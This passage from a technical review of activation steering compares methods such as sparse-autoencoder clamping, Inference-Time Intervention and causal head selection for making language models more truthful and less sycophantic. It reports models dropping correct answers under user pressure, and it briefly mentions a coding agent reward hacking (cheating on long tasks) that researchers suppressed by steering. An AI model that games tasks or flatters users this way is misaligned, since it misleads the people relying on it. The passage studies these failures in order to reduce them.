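The coherence scores are close partly because Herbster and colleagues only considered settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence under the good prompt. The methods differed more in longer conversations. When Llama comforted a distressed user over ten turns, coherence declined under the fixed push but held up under both selective methods. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed push but stayed about the same under mirroring. In the five-turn honesty conversations, all three methods stayed coherent,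 though replies under the fixed push were again the most repetitive.

Selective steering did not always protect the model's knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama scored 82.2% without steering and 78.9% when mirroring was used to steer it toward honesty. The fixed push lowered the score by about 13 points and the target rule by about 16. The activations of ordinary exam questions fell around or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule moved many of them to an extreme value. Mirroring moved them in proportion to their distance from the boundary, which was small. But mirroring also restored the least honesty in both models.

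### Clamping features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers were already clamping activations in a different setting, using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a few directions out of a very large set:

z = σ(xW + b), x̂ = zD + b′.

Here W, D, b and b′ are learned, and σ sets small values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and penalises the number of non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is a *feature* with its own direction d in the matrix D. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it.

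To clamp a feature, one replaces its value z with a chosen value c, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the original reconstruction missed. The other features cancel out, which leaves

x + (c − z)d.

This is the ordinary clamp, except that the encoder's reading z takes the place of the projection.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned that feature up, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge (*Golden Gate Claude*). *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the demonstration used very high values, and that at typical values the feature was often active on text unrelated to the bridge. The effect of an extreme clamp is therefore a poor guide to what a feature normally represents.

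Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that adding worked clearly better than clamping, although the two should be similar for these features. A feature is inactive on most tokens, where z = 0 and the clamp adds cd, so the methods differ only where the feature is already active. The experiments steered two sizes of Gemma 2 towards 500 concepts at each of four sites. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

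| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Adding the feature's direction | 0.165 |
| One-sided clamp (a floor) | 0.090 |
| Clamp | 0.088 |
| Adding a difference in means | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.894 |

All the feature scores are very low. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one answer in six had no zeros. The gap between addition and clamping also narrowed in the larger model, to 0.140 against 0.120 at its later layer.

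Clamping to a small c affected the model much as clamping to a large c did, although a small clamp on an inactive feature should do almost nothing. Wu and colleagues' printed formula leaves out σ, which may explain this. Without σ, z is rarely zero, so the clamp makes a sizeable edit to nearly every token even when c is small. The omission may be only shorthand, but if the code matches the formula, the experiment provides little evidence about the usual clamp.

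Better features can make clamping much more effective. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags users had given Stack Exchange posts, and chose a strength for each feature. Clamping these features in Gemma 2 9B scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. Their result shows that poor labels lowered the earlier scores, but they did not test addition, so it does not show whether clamping or adding works better.

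Constant steering can also be too strong over a long answer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering with a feature often made a model repeat a single word, and proposed reducing the steering strength with each token.

### Why one layer might be enough here

Persona capping used a band of layers, while the cap on reward hacking and the target rule both used a single layer. The experiments differ in several ways.

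| | Persona capping | Cap on reward hacking | Target projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.6-27B |
| Layers edited | 8 of 64, 16 of 80 | 1 of 64 | 1 of 80, 1 of 64 |
| Behaviour | Harmful answers in a persona | Cheating in long coding attempts | Dishonesty or coldness under a malicious prompt |
| Direction | Default Assistant against 275 roles | Hacking against declining | Good against bad answers |
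| Tokens edited | All | Generated reasoning only | All |

The model alone can't account for the difference, because both sides include Llama 3.3 70B. The range of tokens edited doesn't offer a simple explanation either. In Llama, the target rule raised honesty to 77 when it edited both the prompt and the reply, but only to 42 when it edited the reply alone. Persona capping edited both, which should have made editing a single layer more effective.

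The behaviour being steered may matter more. A coding agent reasons for thousands of tokens before it cheats, so a cap has many chances to act, and the model then continues from the changed reasoning. A persona jailbreak, by contrast, asks for harmful content straight away. The hacking direction is also more precise, because it contrasts two decisions in the same kind of task, while the Assistant Axis measures harmfulness only indirectly.

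The difference may also come from how far each method moved tokens. The persona threshold limited this movement, whereas the target rule moved tokens far past its boundary, and the strictest caps reduced hacking the most.

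## Truthfulness and sycophancy in heads chosen by probes

Most of the edits so far changed a layer's whole residual stream. Steering can also target individual attention heads, but a 7B model can have 1,024 of them, so testing each head separately takes 32 times as many trials as testing each layer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes training a probe on each head's output and steering the heads whose probes are most accurate.

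### Inference-Time Intervention step by step

They wanted to make LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on each pair and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict whether the answer is true, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
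3. Rank the heads by this held-out accuracy and keep the top K.
4. For each of these heads, compute the difference in means between true and false answers and scale it to length one, giving θ. Also compute σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
5. At every token the model generates, change the head's output from h to h + ασθ.

Multiplying by σ scales the push to the spread of each head's projections. At α = 15, a head whose projections have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a push of 1.5, and one with a standard deviation of 0.4 gets a push of 6.

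Many of the 1,024 probes did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15. Setting α to 15 pushes a head's output 15 standard deviations along θ, far outside its normal range in that direction.

If W is the matrix that maps a head's output back to the residual stream, the pushes in one layer add up to a single constant vector:

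α Σ W σθ, summed over the chosen heads.

The method is therefore equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream between attention and the MLP at each affected layer. The choice of heads determines those vectors.

### Results from 2023

A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so the main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The table shows LLaMA 7B's results when each method could use 5% of the questions.

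| Method | True × informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Steering 48 heads | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Examples and steering | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Examples in the prompt worked better than steering. With half the questions available for training, steering raised the combined score of two chat models built on LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna.

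Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers. In a forum discussion of *Inference-Time Intervention*, one reader estimated that the judge misclassified perhaps 10 to 20% of the answers, and suggested that much of the gain came from a more careful, hesitant style. The multiple-choice results in the 5% test fit this, since the model ranked a true answer first on 25.9% of questions with steering and 25.7% without. But style doesn't easily explain why the same vectors raised multiple-choice accuracy on other benchmarks, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

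Li and colleagues also compared their choices of heads and direction with alternatives, tuning the steering strength separately for each. Steering the selected heads along the difference in means gave a combined score of 42.3%, while steering every head gave 35.4%. At the selected heads, the probe's own direction scored 34.8% and a random direction scored 31.2%. The probes were therefore more useful for choosing heads than for providing the steering direction.

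### A user disputes a correct answer

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, applied the recipe to another failure, sycophancy. In their test, a model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The *sycophancy rate* is the share of correct first answers that become incorrect after the challenge. It was 40.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 51.7% for Llama 3.2 3B.

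Probes were trained to distinguish dialogues in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept one. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and those on MLP outputs peaked at 97.3% around layer 10. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate only for a small group in the middle layers. The contrast between heads was even sharper in Llama.

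The labelled dialogues included the second answer, and reversals often open with phrases such as "My apologies", so a probe may get some of its accuracy from the wording of a reversal already under way. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked instead at the last token before the second answer began. In a pilot with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a difference-in-means direction separated coming reversals from firm answers with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that score was measured on the same 52 dialogues used to compute the direction, and it fell to 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back at all. Both models are smaller than those Genadi and colleagues used, so larger models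 might have a stronger signal.

### Steering the heads, the MLP and the residual stream

Genadi and colleagues steered each site away from sycophancy by adding ασw, where α is negative and w is the probe's direction scaled to length one. Each cell gives the sycophancy rate, then the accuracy of the second answer.

| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% / 42.6% | 51.7% / 37.2% |
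| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% / 48.1% | 37.5% / 48.2% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% / 42.7% | 42.7% / 39.0% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% / 53.6% | 25.0% / 49.3% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% / 39.6% | 44.4% / 39.8% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% / 46.9% | 44.2% / 39.0% |

The percentages match a test set of 164 questions. In Llama, steering the heads cut reversals from 44 of 85 correct first answers to 21 of 84, a large effect. In Gemma, it cut them from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Gemma still gave 18 more correct second answers with steering. About ten of these came from correcting wrong first answers after the challenge, so steering did more than make Gemma keep its first answers.

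The gains were uneven on other question sets. On MMLU, steering heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama, where the prompt did about as well. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the rate barely changed in Gemma and fell from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama.

Genadi and colleagues conclude that attention heads are the best place to steer. The table shows that the head edits worked better, but not that the residual stream is a poor site. In Llama, adding a fixed vector to a head's output is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, just as in Inference-Time Intervention. The successful edit can therefore be made in the residual stream too, so the difference in results must come from the vectors, their strengths and the layers where they are added.

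The probe direction is a likely weakness of the residual-stream edit. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best truthfulness probes steered much less than the difference in means at the same level of side effects. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.1 70B separated two kinds of reasoning step perfectly, but steering along its direction left average tool use at 1.24, compared with 0.24 for the difference in means. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found that probes restricted to causally effective directions often steered about as well as the difference in means. Genadi and colleagues tested neither the difference in means nor restricted probes, so a better vector might close much of the gap between the sites.

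The number of heads or layers steered also matters. The search over heads varied both how many were steered and how strongly. In Llama, steering one MLP layer raised the accuracy of the second answer from 37.2% to 41.5%, but steering four at the same strength per layer lowered it to 36.0%. As with the persona questions, adding layers also raised the total dose.

### Looking at the end of the dialogue

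To explain why steering these heads worked, Genadi and colleagues compared the attention weights of the 32 Gemma heads whose probes were most accurate with those of the 32 whose probes were least accurate. They divided each dialogue into the question, the first answer, the user's objection, the model's apology or concession, and the second answer. While processing the last two parts, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later parts of the dialogue, including the objection. The other 32 spread their attention more evenly.

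Genadi and colleagues' explanation is that steering reduces these heads' attention to the user's doubt and the model's own concession, so the model relies more on its first answer. But a head computes its attention weights from queries and keys before it produces the output that steering changes, so steering leaves that head's weights unchanged at that token. It can alter attention only indirectly, in later layers or at later tokens, and they did not measure attention after steering.

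The attention pattern could instead explain why the probes were accurate. A head that attends to "My apologies" will carry information about that phrase, so a probe can easily detect a reversal. Steering may then work by overwriting the head's output without changing which tokens it attends to. Changing the query or key would test more directly whether steering works through attention.

Other heads may also matter in this kind of dialogue. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. When users named a wrong answer, a group of early heads carried that opinion to the final token. When users asked only "Are you sure?", a different group of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer. Ranking heads by their attention to the user's doubt could miss this second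 kind.

### Truthfulness and resistance to pressure

Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy directions with truthfulness directions built using Li and colleagues' method. In Gemma, steering towards truth made both answers more accurate but hardly changed the sycophancy rate. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 within each head, and the two sets of top 32 heads had 32% in common.

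The negative cosine means that moving a head away from sycophancy also moves it slightly towards truth, because one direction points towards sycophancy and the other towards truth. The two goals therefore do not conflict. The two sets of heads also overlap more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 32 from Gemma's 272 heads would overlap by about 12%.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found much more overlap with a different ranking, based on how much each head's average contribution to the residual stream changed between two kinds of prompt. One ranking compared true statements with false ones, and the other compared prompts in which a user asserted a right answer with prompts in which the user asserted a wrong one. Across twelve models, the two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads. In Gemma 2 2B, they shared 13 of their top 15 heads,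 but only five when the comparison task no longer required judging correctness.

A head has many dimensions, so it can carry different signals along different directions. When Pandey used contested opinions with no correct answer, many of the same heads were again important, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. The low cosine that Genadi and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms, though their steering results do show that the two behaviours can change separately.

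### REAL: ranking heads by learned codes

A linear probe can miss a property that a head encodes non-linearly. Genadi and colleagues tried a small non-linear network as a probe and found a signal in more heads, but steering with it made Gemma's answers worse. This result is weak evidence about the heads, because the steering direction was the weights of the network's final layer. Those weights apply to the network's hidden units, whose coordinates differ from those of the head's output.

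Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, used a non-linear model only to select heads and set their strengths, and kept the difference in means as the direction. For each head, their method works as follows:

1. A small network compresses the head's output into a shorter vector and cuts it into eight segments.
2. It replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, which turns the output into a sequence of eight code numbers. Training favours codes that allow a second network to rebuild the output and that put examples with the same label close together.
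3. Two sequence models learn which codes tend to occur with truthful and untruthful answers. A new example gets the score log p₊(codes) − log p₋(codes), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities under the two models.
4. The head's relevance is the probability that a random truthful example scores higher than a random untruthful one.

They steered the 48 most relevant heads and scaled the steering strength for each head by its relevance relative to that of the most relevant head. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

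| Model | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

The largest gain that Zhan and colleagues highlight, 81.5% over Inference-Time Intervention, comes from the last row. In that case, Inference-Time Intervention had made the model much worse, and REAL beat the unsteered model by only 4.2 points. REAL's average gain over no steering was 6.7 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Inference-Time Intervention failed on the newer models because groups of their attention heads share keys and values, but they did not test this explanation.

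Further tests on Llama 2 7B Chat separated the choice of heads from the choice of strengths. With equal strengths for all heads, steering REAL's top ten heads gave 37.6%, compared with 31.4% for the ten with the best linear probes. Both methods scored 17.8% when they steered all 1,024 heads, which removed any difference in selection.

The advantage also depended on steering strength. With 48 heads and equal strengths, the two selections scored within half a point of each other at strengths of 5 and 10. At 20, the score fell to 26.1% with the older selection but rose to 38.1% with REAL's, and to 42.8% when relevance also set the strengths. The main advantage of REAL's heads therefore seems to be that they can be steered more strongly without lowering the score.

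### IDEEA: a direction for each input

Both methods push a head in the same direction whatever the prompt. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still ranks heads with linear probes, but gives each head several directions and chooses among them at every token.

They first group each head's outputs on truthful examples into n clusters, and do the same for untruthful examples. They then pair each untruthful cluster with a truthful one. The vector between the centres of each pair becomes a steering direction, and they choose the pairing whose directions are most closely aligned.

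Suppose a head has untruthful clusters centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and truthful ones at (1, 4) and (10, 4). Pairing them in that order gives the directions (1, 4) and (0, 4), with a cosine of 0.97. Pairing them the other way gives (10, 4) and (−9, 4), with a cosine of −0.70. The method therefore picks the first pairing. A single difference in means would be (0.5, 4), the average of the two chosen directions.

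During generation, one version uses the direction of the cluster whose centre is closest to the current output. The other, *min-perp*, picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current output, to preserve more of the output's original content. The table gives the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Spectral editing, the strongest of the other methods on average, projects the residual stream onto subspaces linked to the desired behaviour.

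| Model | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | Spectral editing | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7% | 50.9% | 87.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 75.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9% | 46.3% | 27.1% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Min-perp averaged 75%, against 66% for Inference-Time Intervention, although it did slightly worse on Mistral and Gemma 2 9B. Both methods rank heads the same way, so most of this difference probably comes from their directions. Wang, Li and colleagues report an average relative gain over no steering of 34.2% for min-perp and 17.4% for spectral editing, but min-perp's lead comes from Gemma 2 2B. On the other five models, both methods average about 79%.

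Some of the improvement came from fewer uninformative answers. Without steering, 37% of Llama 2 7B's answers were uninformative. Inference-Time Intervention raised this to 45%, while min-perp lowered it to 15%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that truthful answers form several groups, including assertions, hedges and refusals, and that steering along a single direction can produce too many refusals.

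The clusters come from unsteered activations. Editing an early head changes the residual stream, so later heads may produce outputs that no longer fit their clusters. Wang, Li and colleagues did not measure the size of this drift.

### Encoding a property without using it

As with layers, an accurate probe on a head does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Steering a head can also be useful even if the head carries no such information. The ranking of heads also depends on the type of probe. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the 48 heads that REAL selected included few of the 48 that linear probes selected.

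Genadi and colleagues used random directions as a control, which tests the vector but not the choice of heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the choice of heads on Alpaca 7B by steering 16 heads chosen by probes and, separately, 16 random sets of 16 heads. With vectors made by the original method, the probe-chosen heads worked much better, and most random sets had little effect.

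This result supports using the ranking in practice, but it doesn't show that truthfulness is located in those heads. Both the ranking and the steering vectors come from the same activations. A head whose probe has low accuracy may also have a noisy difference in means, so steering it could fail because the vector is bad, not because the head is a bad place to steer.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If o contains the outputs of all heads in a layer, the edit adds

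(a·o)Wb

to the residual stream. Training adjusts a and b to make true answers more likely than false ones, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the probe-chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model. Among 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough for a similar result, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

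The experiment shows that many heads can transmit an effective edit, but the edit can still depend on information from other heads. Only b is restricted, so a can still set the edit's strength using the outputs of every head in the layer. Heads with accurate probes might still be useful for detecting when to steer. They also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, not what it writes.

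Removing heads tests whether the model normally relies on them. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed about 70%. These heads evidently helped the model resist false claims, but Pandey had not chosen them by probe accuracy. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads with probes, then keeps only those whose removal lowers a behaviour score.

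Steering heads chosen by probes can also make a model perform worse. In *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026), steering the heads that best predicted whether a maths answer would be correct lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from about 41% to 24%, while steering heads chosen for their effect on the output improved it.

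## Heads chosen by their causal effect

A probe's accuracy measures how well a head's output predicts a behaviour. Causal scoring alters the head's output and measures how much the model's answer changes. This usually takes more computation, but it is much closer to what steering does.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry a task from worked examples to the answer. Their prompts might list words with their opposites and end with a new word. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's effect is

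P(right answer, with the head replaced) − P(right answer, with nothing replaced).

Suppose a model has three heads, and two shuffled prompts give these probabilities of the right answer:

| Head replaced | First prompt | Second prompt | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

Head A ranks first, head B has almost no effect, and head C lowers the probability of the right answer. A probe could still be most accurate on head B.

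Todd and colleagues averaged each head's causal effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages: 10 of 448 in GPT-J, 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. To build a task's function vector, they took each selected head's average output on that task, mapped it to the residual stream and summed the results. They then added the vector to the last token's residual stream at a single layer, about a third of the way through the model, rather than editing the heads themselves. Shih and colleagues later added the same kind of vector to shuffled prompts.

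On six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and past tenses, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts and from 6% to 58% on prompts with no examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream in the same way gave only 80% on shuffled prompts and 10% with no examples. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 52% to 97% on shuffled prompts and from 8% to 84% with no examples. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

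*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared function-vector heads with heads that represent a concept similarly across formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. It found the two groups at similar depths, but almost no head was in the top 20 of both. Most heads had no measurable effect on the answer.

### Scoring a head on a whole response

The function-vector score needs a single right answer, and behaviours such as refusing or writing verse have none. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, instead use the probability of an entire response. They start from pairs of prompts that differ in one token:

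| Behaviour | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Instructions to plant a flower | Instructions to plant a bomb |
| Criticising | I love this haiku. Critique it for me. | I hate this haiku. Critique it for me. |
| Writing verse | Respond in prose. What is truth? | Respond in verse. What is truth? |

The model answers both prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then run the original prompt again, replace one head's output with its output on the contrasting prompt, and compute

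score = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response).

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the unedited model gives a poem −220 and a prose answer −150, a difference of −70. If replacing head A's output changes these to −190 and −160, its score is −30. If replacing head B's changes them to −218 and −150, its score is −68, so A ranks higher. The formula leaves out the unedited difference of −70, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every head.

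*Attribution patching* approximates this score for all heads with two forward runs and one backward run per pair, instead of a separate run for each head. It multiplies the change in a head's output by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that output. A third variant, the *knockout*, sets a head's output to zero on the original prompt and needs no contrasting prompt.

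The experiments steered Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, using 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, fluency and relevance. For each way of ranking heads, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested 12 proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%, and ten steering strengths. The average success rate across these settings, the models, the behaviours and three kinds of edit was 40% with either form of patching, 34% with probes, 27% with random heads and 26% with knockouts.

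Knockouts may do badly because a head that promotes verse on prompts for verse could be writing nothing relevant on a prose prompt, so setting it to zero there changes little. Other heads can also compensate for a missing one, so single knockouts understate a head's role, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes.

The advantage of patching over probes was largest for adding a difference in means, where patching averaged 51% and probes averaged 37%. The averages were 39% and 37% for overwriting a head's output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, and 31% and 29% for a trained edit.

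An average over the whole grid includes many settings that nobody would choose, so the next table shows the highest success rate across all strengths for adding a difference in means in Qwen, with limits on the share of heads steered.

| Ranking | Refusing, up to 5% of heads | Refusing, up to 10% | Verse, up to 5% | Verse, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 90% | 90% | 80% | 82% |
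| Attribution patching | 80% | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Knockouts | 30% | 92% | 74% | 96% |
| Probes | 56% | 58% | 36% | 44% |
| Random | 68% | 94% | 20% | 98% |

Choosing heads by patching works clearly better than choosing them at random when at most 5% of heads can be steered. With up to 10%, random heads do at least as well, although their success varies greatly between draws. One random 6% of the heads produced verse 98% of the time, while the random 4% and 5% never did at any strength. Steering every head at α = 1 succeeded 94% of the time on both behaviours. In Qwen, then, patching allowed steering with fewer heads but did not raise the best success rate.

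Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured these success rates on the same prompts they used to score the heads. On new prompts, the best combinations succeeded 40 to 80% of the time for refusing, 20 to 80% for verse and only 10 to 30% for sycophancy. The original sycophancy prompts used opinions about haiku, while the new ones used opinions attributed to experts. The vector may therefore have captured the difference between "love" and "hate" more than a general tendency to agree with users.

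### Predicting a head's effect on the first word

In COMPASS, Dutta and colleagues estimate a head's effect from the model's weights. They told models to answer maths problems without showing their working, and recorded each head's output just before the answer began. They push a head as in Inference-Time Intervention, with θ pointing from the average output before wrong answers to the average output before right ones. In the same notation, one unit of push adds δ = Wσθ to the residual stream.

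To find out whether δ would matter, they compared how often right and wrong answers began with each token, p₊ and p₋. If U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, the head's score is

s = (p₊ − p₋)·Uδ.

Suppose "To" begins 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and "$" begins 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The difference p₊ − p₋ is (0.4, −0.4). A head that raises the score of "To" by 2 and of "$" by 1 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A head that raises both by 2 gets zero, however accurately its output predicts a right answer.

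The formula leaves out what later layers do to δ, so Dutta and colleagues compared only heads near the end of the network. In one search, the best range was the last layer in Llama and the last two layers in Qwen. They steered eight heads in each model. The table gives accuracy on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then competition problems (MATH-500).

| Heads steered | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 4 12B |
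|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% / 42.4% | 76.2% / 55.2% | 49.4% / 68.4% |
| Eight with the best probes | 73.8% / 23.6% | 71.9% / 30.6% | 22.3% / 30.3% |
| Eight chosen by COMPASS | 83.7% / 45.2% | 89.8% / 77.8% | 88.0% / 79.8% |

The choice of both heads and direction mattered. In a separate run on MATH-500, Llama scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with steering at the chosen heads. Steering eight random heads from the same layer gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in random directions gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, steering only the best of the eight chosen heads kept more than half of the gain.

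But these heads may contribute little to the reasoning. The steered models tended to begin with "To" and then write out a short derivation, despite instructions not to. On GSM8K, Llama's average answer grew from 93 tokens to 143. Like the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, which also favoured "To", the eight heads could be starting a derivation that the rest of the network carries out. Adding "To" to the prompt would test this.

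The selected heads also improved results by 1 to 15 points on problem sets that Dutta and colleagues had not used for fitting. All of these tests were in mathematics, so it is unknown whether other abilities got worse.

### Three heads in one layer

*Steering at the Source* first finds the attention layer where a persona's direction turns sharply, then ranks the heads in that layer by a score. For each head i, let aᵢ be the difference between its mean outputs on persona and neutral responses, mapped to the residual stream. The sum of these vectors over all heads is a, the same difference for the whole attention output. The head's score is aᵢ·a.

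Suppose three heads have vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their sum, a, is (3, 2), and their scores are 9, 5 and −1. The scores always add up to a·a, here 13, so each measures the head's share of the layer's persona vector. The third head's share is negative because it writes partly against the persona.

In layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, the same three heads scored high for all six personas tested, from evil to humorous. Three heads in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B also scored high for all six. The score is only geometric, but two causal checks supported it. Steering any of these heads alone strengthened the personas. When Qwen was prompted to adopt a persona, zeroing the high-scoring heads in the key layers sharply weakened the persona, but zeroing random heads did not.

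To compare sites fairly, the experiments measured how strongly steering at each one could bring out a trait while the text's coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached a score of 61 out of 100, compared with 29 for the whole attention output, 30 for the residual stream after attention and 18 for the residual stream after the MLP. The three heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both models and both strengthening and weakening traits. Three of the four exceptions were attempts to make Llama more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to fabrication.

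The proposed explanation is that the residual stream mixes information from all earlier layers, so steering it amplifies unrelated noise. But as with Inference-Time Intervention, the same constant shift could be applied to the residual stream, so the gain must come from excluding the other heads' contributions from the steering vector.

The head edits usually did the least damage to general knowledge and instruction-following, although residual-stream edits sometimes did less when strengthening harmful personas. Knowledge tests did not reliably reveal incoherent text. Steering Qwen's residual stream lowered MMLU scores by at most half a percent for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

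### Heads that write the relevant words

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, choose heads by the words their outputs promote. The method, LocUS, works as follows:

1. Collect tokens linked to the property from the example texts, such as "terrible" and "great" for the sentiment of film reviews. Each token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its score.
2. Record each head's contribution to the stream on sample texts, and rebuild it as closely as possible from 50 of these directions, using the same 50 for every text.
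3. Score the head by the share of its contribution that the rebuilt version captures, 1 − ‖Y − Ŷ‖²/‖Y‖², where Y holds the real contributions and Ŷ the rebuilt ones.
4. Keep the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average head.

The score involves no patching, so it describes what a head writes but doesn't measure the head's effect on behaviour. The threshold sets the number of heads automatically. It selected 32 to 49 heads, or 3 to 5%, in each 7B or 8B model, and about 3% of the 6,080 heads in DeepSeek 67B.

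LocUS also restricts the steering vector it adds to each head, to remove unwanted differences between the two groups of texts. Tallini and colleagues find the directions in the head's output that raise the scores of 20 relevant tokens, and discard the part of the vector outside the span of those directions. If the span covered the first two of three coordinates, (3, 4, 2) would become (3, 4, 0). When a head outputs 128 numbers, the span covers 20 of the 128 dimensions.

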